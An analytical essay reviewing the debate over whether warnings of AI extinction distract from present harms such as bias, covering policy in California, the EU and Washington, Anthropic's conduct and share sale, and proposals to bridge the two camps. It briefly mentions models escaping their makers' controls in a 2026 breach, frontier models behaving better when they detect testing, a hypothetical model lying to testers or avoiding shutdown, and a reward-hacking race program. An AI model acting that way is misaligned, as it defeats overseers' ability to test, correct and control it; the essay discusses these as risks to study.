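Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) argue in the journal *AI and Ethics* that apocalyptic scenarios already shape policy. They point out that Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, repeated the Center for AI Safety's extinction warning in a speech in September 2023. A year later the Commission made Yoshua Bengio chair of a group working on its code of practice for general-purpose AI. In California, the Center helped draft SB 1047, a bill that would have required safety testing of the most powerful models and made their developers legally liable.

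Bareis and his co-authors also reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI. Almost none discussed the chips, money, infrastructure or politics that a dangerous AI would depend on, and many gave probabilities and dates for what might happen. Bareis and his co-authors think these numbers make speculation look like measurement. When politicians read that a policy would cut the risk of catastrophe by a certain percentage, they take this as an instruction to adopt it. The co-authors argue that effort spent on one possible future "inevitably" reduces the effort available for another future or for the present.

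Their examples show that powerful politicians have listened to people who fear extinction. They don't show that any law on present harms suffered as a result, and some of them weaken the argument. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, which Bareis and colleagues mention only in a footnote. They also say that the ties of the investors Peter Thiel and Marc Andreessen to Vice President JD Vance helped move existential risk to the centre of American policymaking. But by the time their article appeared, the White House's AI advisers had publicly dismissed the danger.

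California offers a better test, because the same people dealt with both kinds of bill. In 2024, while SB 1047 got most of the publicity, the legislature also passed several bills on deepfakes and other fake content, and Newsom signed them. In 2025 he signed SB 53, which makes the largest developers publish how they handle catastrophic risks. The law sets the threshold for a catastrophe at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, which is far short of extinction. Two weeks later he signed a law that requires operators of companion chatbots to have a plan for users who talk about suicide. The bills on extreme risks evidently did not stop California from legislating on present harms.

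The European Union's AI Act addresses both present harms and the risks of more advanced AI. It bans some existing practices, such as social scoring, regulates AI used in hiring and lending, and places extra duties on the developers of the most capable models. President Biden's 2023 executive order covered bias, fraud and lost jobs as well as the safety of powerful systems.

President Trump revoked that order in January 2025, and concern about extreme risks soon lost support in Washington. According to Obsolete's *The Doomers Feel Undeterred*, the disappointing launch of GPT-5 that August encouraged people who had never liked the warnings. David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, said the "Doomer narratives were wrong". His colleague Sriram Krishnan called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction".

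If fear of extinction had been holding back action on bias or surveillance, such action should have increased as the fear subsided. The federal government showed little sign of this. Congress did pass the Take It Down Act in 2025, which makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones, but senators had introduced it the year before. Obsolete observed that accelerationists, who worry that regulation will stifle AI, stood to gain, and that AI ethics researchers would not get the same opening. Krishnan had borrowed the critics' word without proposing that the government protect gig workers instead.

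A new administration had taken office at the same time, so this isn't a clean experiment. But it does suggest that the two causes can have a common opponent, since a government that wants AI companies left alone will probably disappoint both Gebru and Hinton.

Extreme risks returned to political debate in 2026, after the Hugging Face breach and "Pacing the Frontier", and by September even the Treasury secretary was arguing against a pause. Researchers could use this return as a second chance to test whether warnings of extinction draw attention away from present harms, by counting the hearings, witnesses and staff that lawmakers gave to each kind of harm before and after it. This count would be more informative than a list of laws, which would omit bills that nobody had time to write.

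The critics' best institutional evidence comes from the AI companies' own rules. Leading developers publish frameworks stating which dangerous capabilities would make them stop or add safeguards. Silva notes that these cover chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, but that most have no threshold for discrimination. NVIDIA and Cohere are exceptions. A company can still act on bias without a formal threshold. In February 2024, Google took part of its Gemini image generator offline because it produced biased and historically inaccurate pictures. But those pictures had embarrassed Google publicly, and the bias of a model that marks down loan applications from one neighbourhood may never become public.

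### Does the argument count against the risk itself?

Torben Swoboda and his co-authors set out the distraction argument formally in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*. In their reconstruction, talk of existential risk increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy debates, allows companies to steer discussion toward the future, and leads politicians to write laws about systems that don't exist yet. The argument is that if such talk has these effects, it distracts from the harm AI does today.

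They find little support for any of the four. Investment in generative AI soared, but they think ChatGPT caused both the investment and the alarm. Executives are prominent in debates about AI, as they are in debates about tobacco and energy, where they usually play risks down. Companies have often responded to immediate harms that threaten their brands, and politicians have kept passing laws about present problems. Even if all four effects were real, warnings of extinction would not necessarily draw attention away from present harms, because concern about one danger of a technology can make people look harder at its other dangers.

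Swoboda and colleagues conclude that the argument is "largely unsupported", but they allow that some trade-offs exist. For instance, the time developers spend removing bias and abuse from training data might reduce present harms but do nothing to prevent an AI takeover. One co-author, Risto Uuk, works at the Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter. His affiliation is a reason to check their evidence, and some of it is thin. They rely partly on Google searches for AI ethics holding steady or rising, which is weak evidence of how a foundation or a parliament sets its priorities.

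Their reconstruction also shows how little the argument would prove if it succeeded. Its conclusion is about the effects of talking about existential risk, so it doesn't challenge any of Carlsmith's six premises. If news of an approaching hurricane kept a town's fire brigade from reaching a burning house, that would be a serious failure, but it wouldn't make the hurricane any less likely to arrive.

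Many critics, clearly including Gebru and her co-authors, also believe that the risk is negligible or imaginary. If they are right, any time spent on extinction risk is wasted, even if it takes nothing from other work. If the AI researchers' median estimate of 5% is anywhere near right, some effort to reduce the risk is worthwhile even if present harms get slightly less attention. People who disagree this much about the danger will not agree on what counts as a distraction, even with better data on grants and hearings.

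### Do present harms crowd out extreme ones?

The same argument can be made in reverse. If attention, money and lawmakers' time are limited, a Senate hearing on deepfakes takes time that senators could have spent on the risk of losing control of AI. Someone who thinks extinction is likely could accuse Gebru of distracting people from it.

Hoes and Gilardi had a group who read only about immediate harms, so their data could show whether those headlines made people less worried about extinction, but their article examines only whether warnings of extinction distract from present harms. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who work for campaign groups, tested messages on the public. They argue that appeals based on extinction have failed to mobilise people for long, partly because people avoid thinking about death, and that concern about AI rises when the message is about jobs, relationships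 or mental health. If so, talk of present harms may draw in people who would otherwise have ignored the subject. But a parent who joins a campaign out of worry about chatbots may want age limits, which would do nothing to prevent an AI takeover.

Spending on present harms has clearly not left extreme risks short of money. In 2026 Coefficient Giving alone expected to commit about ten times Humanity AI's average annual budget. It says that its main constraint is a shortage of its own staff, and that the field has more promising projects than people to work on them. Someone who audits hiring software might be able to help, but the field mostly lacks people with particular technical skills. Silva's count also gives no sign that work on ethics has slowed the growth of safety research. Only a tiny part of that research, 28 papers, dealt with the most extreme dangers, but this was mainly because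 safety researchers chose to write about other things.

The best example of the reverse, concern about present harms drawing attention away from extinction, is Newsom's veto of SB 1047. He objected that the bill focused on the largest models and overlooked smaller, specialised ones that could prove just as disruptive. His objection is close to the argument that warnings of extinction are a distraction, and it helped to stop a law aimed at catastrophe. But Newsom also said that the bill could burden California's AI companies and hold back innovation, so it is hard to tell how much the smaller models influenced his decision. The veto also created no new rules for those models.

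## What harm are the warnings themselves said to do?

Warnings of extinction could do harm even if they don't take away from work on present harms. The editors of *Nature* argued this in a June 2023 editorial headed "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". The AI Now Institute, which studies the social consequences of AI, republished the main passage. The editors wrote that the image of AI as an all-powerful machine makes nations compete to develop and control it, and that this helps technology companies by encouraging investment and weakening arguments for regulating them. They also objected that a homogeneous group of executives and technologists dominated the debate. Other critics worry that alarm leads to fatalism or violence.

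### Are the warnings advertising?

A company that says its product could overpower humanity is also telling investors that the product is extremely powerful. Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, calls extinction a story that the AI industry has imposed. The best evidence for this view comes from Anthropic's sale of shares to the public in November 2026. Max Tegmark, in the Future of Life Institute's *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026), accuses the company's executives of warning the public that self-improving AI could cause extinction while boasting to prospective investors that this same technology is their "competitive advantage".

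But warnings have also done the companies some harm. Martin reports that AI stocks fell in the days after Dario Amodei called for a slower pace in September, and that Sam Altman said safety concerns would delay OpenAI's share sale. Anthropic told investors that its position on safety might bring "political backlash", Stanciuc reports in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety* (2026). The company also pushed back its release schedule and delayed the first stage of training its next model by six weeks, according to VandeHei and Allen in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (2026).

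Some of these examples are weaker than others. In April 2026 Anthropic held its Mythos model back from general release because it could help hackers. But Dispatches' *AI and Its Discontents* notes that the company gave it to selected corporations, including Amazon, Apple and Microsoft, which may find a model more attractive if it is too dangerous for the public. Six weeks is a short delay, and Anthropic went ahead with its share sale. OpenAI's postponement is harder to explain as marketing, though a company can have several reasons for a delay and mention only the most flattering one.

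The advertising theory also applies only to people with something to sell. Jacob Coxon was leaving Anthropic when he made his accusations, and most of the researchers who told AI Impacts there was a 5% chance of catastrophe gained nothing by choosing that number over 0%. Companies may well profit from some warnings, but this can't explain why so many other people share the worry.

### Rules that only large companies can afford

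David Sacks, who now co-chairs President Trump's science and technology council, makes a different commercial charge. In October 2025 he wrote that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", as Pietsch (2025) reported in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*. Regulatory capture occurs when an industry shapes rules to serve its own interests. Sacks used the phrase again after Amodei proposed binding federal rules on 30 November 2026. He said the plan would impose "fixed costs that big labs can absorb" and not work for the many small custom models that businesses use.

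Required audits and certification can favor large companies over small ones. A $5 million audit would cost a company with $50 billion in annual revenue 0.01% of that revenue, but it would cost a start-up with $10 million half of its revenue. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) points out that the largest companies also have the lawyers, security teams and government contacts to get through a complicated certification process.

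How much this matters depends on which companies the rules cover. California's SB 53 places its main duties on the largest developers. Amodei's plan includes a wait before a company can use a new model to develop the next one, which would most affect the leaders in automated research, including Anthropic. But safety advocates also worry about small models that anyone can download and strip of their safeguards. Exempting start-ups may therefore leave some dangerous systems unregulated, but covering those systems may protect the biggest companies from competition.

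Sacks would rather rely on product liability, under which companies pay for the harm their products do. *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in September he also told the two companies they were free to slow down without asking for anything in return. Liability is less of a burden on small companies, since a careful one pays nothing in advance. It suits ordinary harms, such as those from a faulty medical product. But it is weakest against the dangers that the warnings are about, because a company can't pay for a disaster that costs more than the company is worth, and nobody would be left to sue after an extinction.

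The *Nature* editors thought fear weakened the case for regulation, while Sacks thinks it leads to too much regulation. Both could be right if fear prevented rules for existing products but led to licences for new ones. So far, it has had little of either effect in Washington. VandeHei and Allen counted eleven weeks between Amodei's first and second calls for a slowdown, with no new laws in between.

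### When does a motive matter?

Sacks said in March 2026 that Anthropic might have been motivated by ideology rather than a wish to shut out competitors, according to MRC Free Speech America (2026), a campaign group. His objection to the rules doesn't depend on the company's motive, because a sincere company can also propose a law that happens to protect it. Amodei rejected the charge of regulatory capture when Sacks first made it, as Nolan (2025) reported in *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*. Sacks has interests too. Axios' *New AI battle* (2025) raised the question of whether he was being hypocritical, since he and others on the White House's AI team came from wealthy parts of the technology business.

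Suppose a salesman tells Teresa that cheap X-ray programs miss small tumours, and that hospitals should be allowed to buy only certified software, such as his. She can test the first claim by running the cheap programs on old scans whose outcomes she knows. If they miss the tumours, he is right about that, even though he earns a commission. But his financial interest is a good reason to have somebody else write the certification rules.

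Several critics of the companies treat AI similarly. In *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI*, Noah (2026) wants regulation but doesn't want Anthropic and OpenAI to design it. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) is willing to suppose that Amodei's concern is genuine, and asks whether the industry should police itself at all. In *The men building AI want us to fear it*, Samrat X and Sharma (2026) suspect self-serving motives but think that dismissing the danger could be catastrophic.

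Teresa can test a claim on old cases, but nobody can test a claim about extinction that way. The philosopher Huw Price, in a peer-reviewed reply to *Nature*, objected that its editors had attacked scientists' motives by comparing their concerns to "a magician's sleight of hand". *Big bang, low bar* (Price 2024) argues that people whose interests a safety team threatens have reasons to attack its character, so a well-run institution should ignore such attacks unless they affect the credibility of the advice. Price's example is the space shuttle *Challenger*. In January 1986 engineers warned that cold weather could make the seals in its booster rockets fail. NASA officials were scornful, managers overruled the engineers, and seven people died.

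Price's exception matters a great deal for AI. Anyone can examine Carlsmith's six premises without trusting Carlsmith, but when a company describes what its unreleased models can do, the public has to take its word. That makes the company's motives relevant and outside inspection valuable. Gary Marcus, who calls the end-of-the-world scenarios absurd fantasies, made a similar distinction about Coxon. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026), Marcus objects to people spreading lies about Coxon's career or calling him a Democratic operative without real evidence. He thinks Coxon was well placed to describe what people at OpenAI and Anthropic believe, but that some of his other claims were speculative or outside his expertise.

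The title of Price's article is his slogan for a principle of risk management: the worse a possible disaster, the less likely it must be before we can safely ignore it. He takes commercial flying, with about one serious accident in 10 million flights, as a rough upper limit on acceptable risk. Even the superforecasters in the 2022 tournament gave AI a 0.38% chance of causing extinction by 2100, which is 38,000 times the risk of a flight. Spread evenly over the 78 years, it is still nearly 500 times that risk each year. Price admits that the probabilities for AI are rough and contested, but says that people managing risks often have nothing better.

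This is a strong argument for investigating the danger but a weaker one for warning about it as forcefully as possible, because a warning that made governments reckless could make the disaster more likely.

### Do they push countries into a race?

*An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), by Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, distinguishes the risks of talking about an AI race, of having one, and of somebody winning it. Talk of a race can make countries see each other as rivals and discourage them from cooperating, even if nobody is racing yet. A real race gives developers a reason to cut corners on safety and raises the risk of conflict. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh wanted researchers to help describe AI in ways that encouraged countries to work together.

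They were criticising talk of winning, which is different from warnings of extinction. Someone who warns about AI usually says both that it will be immensely powerful and that people may not be able to control it. A government that believes only the first claim has a reason to hurry, while one that believes both has a reason to stop its rivals and itself. But believing both does not guarantee restraint. Leopold Aschenbrenner took the danger seriously and still urged the United States to compete fiercely.

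In 2026, however, officials mostly used talk of a race to argue against restrictions. Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026) reports that in June Sacks warned against restricting access to America's most advanced models, saying this could undercut Trump's strategy for competing with other countries. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent likewise cited China as a reason not to pause. Some of those who warn have meanwhile sought agreement between countries. On 30 November Demis Hassabis endorsed a call by the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, for a global pact to keep humans in control of AI.

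The *Nature* editors themselves wrote that an arms race over military AI was already under way, so warnings of extinction can't be its only cause, though they may have made it worse. An official who had never heard that AI could decide humanity's future might care less about China's progress. To measure that effect, researchers would need to know what governments would have done without the warnings, and they have no country to use as a clean comparison.

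### A small circle with shared ideas

When technology leaders write public letters about AI, they are "essentially drawing boundaries around who counts as an expert", Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute told *Nature*. In *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues examine how such a circle sustains itself through online forums and career advice, forecasting, safety research, and prize competitions. They argue that effective altruism, longtermism and the study of existential risk supplied AI safety's founding ideas, and that the field's community-building and research reinforce each other. Its members have since spread through companies, universities and policy organisations.

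A student could discover existential risk from AI on a forum, get career advice from its members, win a prize they judge, and later appear in the news as an independent expert. If everyone she meets has read the same essays, their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, even if they are all honest.

The criticism fits some of the evidence about AI risk better than the rest. The tournament experts' ties to effective altruism may help explain their high estimates, but AI Impacts found the same median estimate among researchers who had hardly thought about the subject as among everyone else. Effective altruists may have popularised the question without determining how outsiders answer it.

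In *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024), Timnit Gebru and Émile P. Torres trace the wish to build AGI back to twentieth-century eugenics. They link the two through seven overlapping movements covered by the acronym, including transhumanism, effective altruism and longtermism. They argue that people who promise AGI will bring utopia and people who fear it will bring extinction share this tradition, and that both have helped to make building AGI seem like a sensible goal. They want engineers to build systems with a limited, well-defined purpose, because nobody can properly test a machine that is supposed to do everything.

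The obvious objection is that an idea's origins don't settle whether it is true. Francis Galton coined the word "eugenics" and also devised the statistical idea of correlation, but a hospital that uses correlation to study its patients isn't endorsing his views on breeding. Carlsmith's premises are likewise true or false regardless of who first wrote them down. Scholarly writing on the subject also seems less unified than the word "bundle" suggests. Human-IST's *AI going rogue?* (2026), a summary of the literature review by Bareis and his team, describes the discussion as fragmented, but also as full of bold claims with little support.

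Gebru and Torres could answer that studying a group's history reveals assumptions its members no longer notice. One is that somebody is bound to build AGI, so the only question is who. The companies use it to explain why they keep going, and it deserves scrutiny wherever it came from. The point about testing doesn't depend on the history.

Warnings have attracted a broader range of people since 2023. Steve Bannon and Prince Harry both signed the 2025 call for a prohibition on superintelligence. But it is easier to sign a text than to influence what it asks for, and Kak's complaint was about who sets the boundaries.

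### Fatalism and violence

If people believe extinction is close and unavoidable, they may give up on preventing it. Coxon told the television journalist Anderson Cooper that humanity might not be here in five years. Marcus thinks constant attention to such scenarios has made matters worse. In *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, Sacks told CBS News, "I think this is becoming a panic."

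Dozens of politicians in the United States and elsewhere reacted immediately to Coxon's resignation by calling for new safety rules, according to Thompson (2026) in *AI Safety Is Having a Moment*. Ordinary readers may have reacted differently, but the politicians' response is hard to reconcile with the idea that alarm simply paralyses people.

Fatalism is easier to find inside the industry. Martin describes a "collective fatalism", the belief that if a technology is possible, somebody will eventually invent it. Thompson imagines a later species reading what AI's builders wrote and concluding that the belief that they had no choice had poisoned their judgement. Such fatalism lets people go on building a technology that frightens them. Warnings may not have created it, but a warning that offers no way to stop building would do nothing to reduce it.

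In April 2026 someone attacked Altman's home with a Molotov cocktail, which got no further than a driveway gate. *On AI Doom*, a newsletter essay published the following month, reports that the suspect was carrying documents about his belief that AI companies were driving humanity toward near-certain extinction.

The essay notes that this belief is not far from what some leading voices say. One attack can't show how often warnings lead to violence, and a true warning can also reach a violent person. Hospitals warn people about an epidemic even though somebody might attack a laboratory. But the attack is a reason to be careful about claiming certainty. A person who thinks extinction is nearly inevitable may feel there is nothing to lose, while a person who puts the chance at 5% has good reason to keep working through laws, research and argument. The surveys and forecasts also give the least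 support to claims that extinction is nearly certain. Hurting one executive would not stop his company, let alone its competitors.

### Companies that warn and keep building

Many people are more troubled by the companies' later actions than by their warnings. On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares were due to start trading, a coalition published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. The signatories accuse the company of warning that self-improving AI could escape human control while racing "to build it first". They say it has quietly weakened its safety pledges and lobbied for self-serving regulation, and conclude that it "is not a safe AI company".

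According to *'Not a safe AI company'* (Constantin, 2026), the Center for AI Safety organised the statement. The Future of Life Institute promoted it, and the Institute's co-founders Tegmark and Anthony Aguirre signed it. The Institute's press release attributes a sentence about curbing Anthropic's "political influence" to the statement, but that sentence is not in the published text.

The signatories agree on very little else. Nate Soares thinks superintelligence built with present methods would kill everyone, while Marcus thinks such fears are absurd. Torres is a fierce critic of the movements that Soares's ideas come from. Thomas Dietterich had refused to take part in AI Impacts' survey. Guillaume Verdon founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible. Price, who had defended scientists against attacks on their motives, signed too. His positions are consistent, since someone can think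 a warning deserves a hearing and also think that the company issuing it is behaving badly.

Some signatories have interests of their own. Igor Babuschkin, for example, runs an AI company and co-founded xAI, a rival of Anthropic. Financial interests, including Anthropic's in its share price, don't make the accusations or the warnings false.

The Future of Life Institute bases its case largely on Anthropic's own record. Anthropic's investor filing disclosed that Claude writes more than 90% of the company's code, and METR found that AI development there had nearly doubled in speed. Its 2023 pitch to investors had already included an algorithm for "AI self-teaching". In February 2026 Anthropic changed its Responsible Scaling Policy, the rules it had set itself for dangerous models, and dropped its promise to pause unilaterally. It had also declined to support California's SB 1047 until legislators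 removed key provisions.

In a passage that Lawfare quotes, Anthropic calls its decision to build a technology it fears "a calculated bet". If powerful AI is coming anyway, the company would rather have developers who focus on safety at the frontier than leave the field to others. Dropping the promise to pause is consistent with this, because a company that stops alone gives up its place at the frontier. But the promise was one of the few ways for outsiders to check whether Anthropic was more careful than its rivals, and without it they have to rely more on trust.

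The bet works only if Anthropic is more careful than its competitors and its presence doesn't speed them up. A company trailing far behind could plausibly say its pace makes little difference. Karpf observes that Anthropic is currently winning the race, which makes that defence much harder. The best reply is that a leader can use its advantage to make time for safety work, and the six-week delay is a small example. A company serious about this would have to show how much of its lead it was willing to give up.

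Aguirre asked Anthropic to stop its drive toward recursive self-improvement and to push for binding laws that would make competitors stop too. Twelve days later Amodei proposed legislation for the whole industry, writing that "the only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law". He did not ask for the permanent halt to self-improvement that Aguirre wanted.

Directing so much anger at the company that warns most is risky. Curi (2026) reports in *Washington's message to AI execs* that lawmakers and the White House see the current AI leaders as a political liability and are losing patience with them. If a chief executive who describes the danger is attacked as a hypocrite by one side and a scaremonger by the other, the next one may keep quiet and build the same system. Critics can reduce the temptation to keep quiet by judging every company on what it builds and which rules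 it opposes, whether or not it talks about safety. Tegmark can't want the warnings to stop, since his charge that Anthropic is endangering everyone makes sense only if the warnings are largely true.

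## Can present harms and extreme risks be handled together?

People who study the dangers of AI often divide them into near-term problems, such as bias and fraud, and long-term ones, such as superintelligence. Baum (2018), in *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence*, called the two camps "presentists" and "futurists" and thought there were better things to focus on than their dispute. Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh argued in *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI* (2019) that it is a mistake to see the two sets of problems as disconnected. The policies and partnerships people form around today's AI will affect how they handle more powerful systems, and people who work on present harms could use the other camp's forecasts and contingency plans.

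### Four questions in place of one

In *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020) found that writers were using "near-term" and "long-term" to refer to four different scales. A problem can be near-term on one scale and long-term on another.

| Dimension | "Near-term" end | "Long-term" end |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | Today's AI systems | Much more advanced systems |
| Impacts | Immediate effects on society | Effects far in the future |
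| Certainty | Well-understood problems | Speculative ones |
| Extremity | Harms of any size | Only the very largest |

The Hugging Face breach of July 2026 fits neither the "near-term" nor the "long-term" label, because models escaping their makers' controls sounds like a long-term worry but had already happened. Prunkl and Whittlestone point out that today's software could have very long-lasting effects on inequality. They think researchers have neglected such questions because these belong to neither camp. "Long-term" is also an odd name for what the most worried people now fear, since Evan Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% was for the next decade.

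The labels can also lead people to answer arguments that nobody made. The computer scientist Oren Etzioni argued against Nick Bostrom's warnings by citing a survey in which most experts did not expect superhuman AI soon. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied that Bostrom had never said it was coming soon. Prunkl and Whittlestone think the real disagreement was about whether anyone could do useful work on the problem yet.

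Separating the four dimensions helps people see what they disagree about, but it doesn't settle what to fund. Two people can agree that an AI takeover would be extreme and is uncertain, and still disagree about whether it needs study or can wait.

### Agreeing on a policy without agreeing on the reasons

Stix and Maas (2021), in *Bridging the Gap*, suggest that the camps borrow an idea from constitutional law, the "incompletely theorised agreement", in which people accept a policy without settling why it is right. Such agreements suit cases where a practical problem can't wait and people are unlikely to resolve the underlying disagreement soon. Stix and Maas credit them with helping to make the Universal Declaration of Human Rights possible.

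They also think divided experts lose influence. In 2003, a public quarrel between the nanotechnology researchers Eric Drexler and Richard Smalley helped reduce their field to a caricature. By contrast, scientists who opposed anti-ballistic missile systems in the 1950s and 1960s kept to concrete goals and built links with Soviet colleagues, which helped lead to the 1972 treaty limiting those systems. A few chosen cases can't prove that unity works, and the missile scientists found it easier to stay united because they all wanted the same thing.

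Suppose a law required developers to let independent testers examine every frontier model before release. Teresa would support it because her hospital might one day buy an X-ray assistant built on such a model, and she would want testers to check whether it missed more tumours in some patients than in others. An alignment researcher who puts the chance of extinction at 30% would support it because testers could look for deception or attempts to avoid shutdown. They don't have to agree about extinction. Both need testers to have access to more than the public version, protection from lawsuits, and the freedom to publish what they find.

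Testing together would also save working time. If arranging access and equipment takes 10 days, and the bias and deception tests take 15 days each, two separate teams would need 25 days each, or 50 in total, while a joint team would need 40.

Stix and Maas warn that an agreement like this can be brittle, because nobody has worked out its limits. If tests showed that a model was excellent at finding tumours in everyone but sometimes lied to its testers, Teresa might want it in her hospital and the alignment researcher might want it blocked. Stix and Maas also call such agreements a stopgap, since settling on a policy too early can cut short a discussion that would have led both sides to a better policy. The worst result is agreement on a vague principle, such as that developers should act responsibly, which ends the argument without producing a policy. They recommend agreeing on something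 as specific as a certification scheme with named tests.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI illustrates the need to be specific. The code tells developers of the most capable models which risks they must assess and reduce. The digital-rights group CDT (2024) complained that the first draft favoured "theoretical safety risks of unclear likelihood" over present risks to fundamental rights for which there was evidence. By the third draft, according to Tech Policy Press' *Human rights are universal, not optional*, the drafters had renamed a second category of risks from "additional" to "optional". CDT's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) reports that this category included discrimination and harm to privacy. It attributes this to a narrow reading of the law that counts only risks caused by a model's unusually advanced capabilities, though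 less advanced models can also discriminate.

In a joint letter that CDT (2025) published, civil-society groups warned that outside assessors would then examine only the risks that developers had identified. The pressure seems to have had some effect. In IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general-purpose AI code of practice*, Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the AI Act, said the final text included important provisions on fundamental rights. Teresa would be wise to get bias added to the list of required tests before she supports a testing law.

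### Catastrophe by accumulation

Geoffrey Hinton, who considers extinction a more serious concern than bias, told CNN in 2023 that Timnit Gebru's concerns were not "existentially serious". In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) argues that some harms of the kind Gebru studies could be. Most warnings describe what Kasirzadeh calls a decisive catastrophe, in which a superintelligent system abruptly kills or overpowers everyone. She also describes an accumulative catastrophe, in which smaller harms from many ordinary AI systems weaken society until a shock causes a collapse from which it can't recover. She compares this to climate change, where each emission seems minor but the total may do irreversible damage.

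Her example is set in 2040 and involves no superintelligence. Deepfakes have made rational public debate almost impossible, governments watch their citizens constantly, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Insecure household devices give criminals a way to attack national networks. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts power on three continents. Markets crash, disinformation makes it harder to restore order, and governments are too busy with their own crises to help each other. Regional conflicts grow into wars.

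It is less clear why the damage would be permanent. Civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is far more connected, and points to how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies everywhere. But the pandemic is weak evidence for permanent damage, because the world recovered from it, and the same connections helped scientists develop vaccines and companies distribute them. Her story is plausible as an account of catastrophic risk, a weaker reading that she allows for, but she gives less reason to think that people could never rebuild.

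If she is right at least about catastrophe, some work on present harms also reduces extreme risks, so the two compete less than the distraction argument assumes. This wouldn't be true of all such work, because, as Kasirzadeh says, not every social risk has existential implications. The tumours that Teresa's software misses, for example, won't cause a power grid to fail. People who study bias may also resent having to justify their work as a way of preventing collapse, since a bank that unfairly refuses someone a loan wrongs that person whether or not a catastrophe follows.

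The two kinds of catastrophe need different defences. Kasirzadeh wants to guard against a decisive catastrophe with centralised control like that over nuclear weapons, including international monitoring of advanced AI and emergency plans. For an accumulative one, she wants many separate bodies that each watch one sector and share warnings, much as financial regulators look for trouble that could spread between banks. She thinks a single framework can include both. But strong central control could leave the most powerful AI in a few hands, and control of AI by a handful of companies is one of the problems in her 2040 scenario.

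### What counts as safety, and who decides?

In *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), written with Bálint Gyevnár, Kasirzadeh also argues against treating AI safety as mainly a matter of existential risk. They think this puts off researchers who care about safety for other reasons and gives the public a false picture of the field. It may also turn people who doubt the extinction forecasts against safety measures in general.

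To find out what researchers had studied, the reviewers searched two databases of scientific papers on 1 November 2023 for AI terms combined with words beginning "safe", "robust" or "align". This produced 2,666 papers, and they found another 117 by tracing citations from 11 influential works. They then removed papers that were not mainly about AI, gave no safety motive or applied only to one narrow use, which left 383. Of the eight types of risk they identified, the most common was noise and outliers, such as wrongly labelled data or unusual inputs that confuse a model. The least common was undesirable behaviour, a category that included a few papers on superintelligence.

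Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh conclude that AI safety is a natural extension of safety engineering in fields such as aviation. Their search terms made this result more likely, because engineers have long used "robust" for methods that cope with messy data, whether or not they think of themselves as safety researchers. They acknowledge that the search also missed most preprints and the online forums where people discuss existential risk. The review is good evidence that a lot of practical work deserves to be called safety research, but weak evidence about what people who call themselves AI safety researchers work on. The comparison with aviation is also limited because frontier models can often detect that they are being tested and could behave better as a result, which aircraft parts can't do.

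In 2023 the philosopher Seth Lazar and Alondra Nelson, a former acting director of the White House's science office, published an article in *Science* called "AI safety on whose terms?" According to *Advocating for Sociotechnical AI Safety with Alondra Nelson in Science*, a summary by Lazar's research group, they opposed a narrowly technical approach to safety and wanted researchers to study an AI system together with the people and institutions around it. For example, X-ray software that misses one tumour in fifty may be safe where a radiologist has time to study every scan, but dangerous where she has to rush. An engineer who tests only the software can't tell whether it will be safe in a particular hospital.

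If a system's safety depends on the people around it, those people have a claim to help define what counts as safe. Stanford HAI's *Workshop on Sociotechnical AI Safety* (2024) describes a meeting Lazar helped organise at Stanford that November, which brought safety researchers together with specialists in fairness and accountability. Stanford's McCoy Family Center for Ethics in Society, one of the hosts, noted that much safety work leaves out community advocacy groups, but that nobody had settled what role they should play. O'Donovan and colleagues, who ran the UCL survey, also call for dialogue between researchers and the public about AI's risks and opportunities.

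Some critics think the term "AI safety" has become too broad. In Semafor's *The risks of expanding the definition of ‘AI safety’*, the investor Mike Solana complained of a "purposeful confusion of terms" between preventing extinction and making image generators show a more diverse range of people. These are different problems, but engineers use "aviation safety" to cover both seat belts and mid-air collisions without confusing the two. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) recommends judging every effort to reduce harm from AI on its merits, whatever its label.

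Brian Chen of the research institute Data & Society had the opposite worry. In November 2023 Kamala Harris, then vice-president, said that governments must address "the full spectrum of AI risk", from threats to humanity to threats to individuals. Chen (2023), in *The Siren Song of “AI Safety”*, objected that even this broad approach tied policy to the idea of "safe AI". Safety can't be the only test, since people could reasonably object to using software to decide asylum claims even if it were accurate, secure and thoroughly tested.

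### Urgent risks first?

The Brookings commentary *Are AI existential risks real—and what should we do about them?* (2025) recommends that policymakers and researchers spend most of their time on urgent risks while research on alignment continues. One reason it gives is that studying today's failures may help with future ones. In one case, developers rewarded a program for collecting points in a computer race, and it went round in circles collecting them instead of finishing. A company that learns to prevent such mistakes gets a more reliable product now and may learn something about controlling superintelligence.

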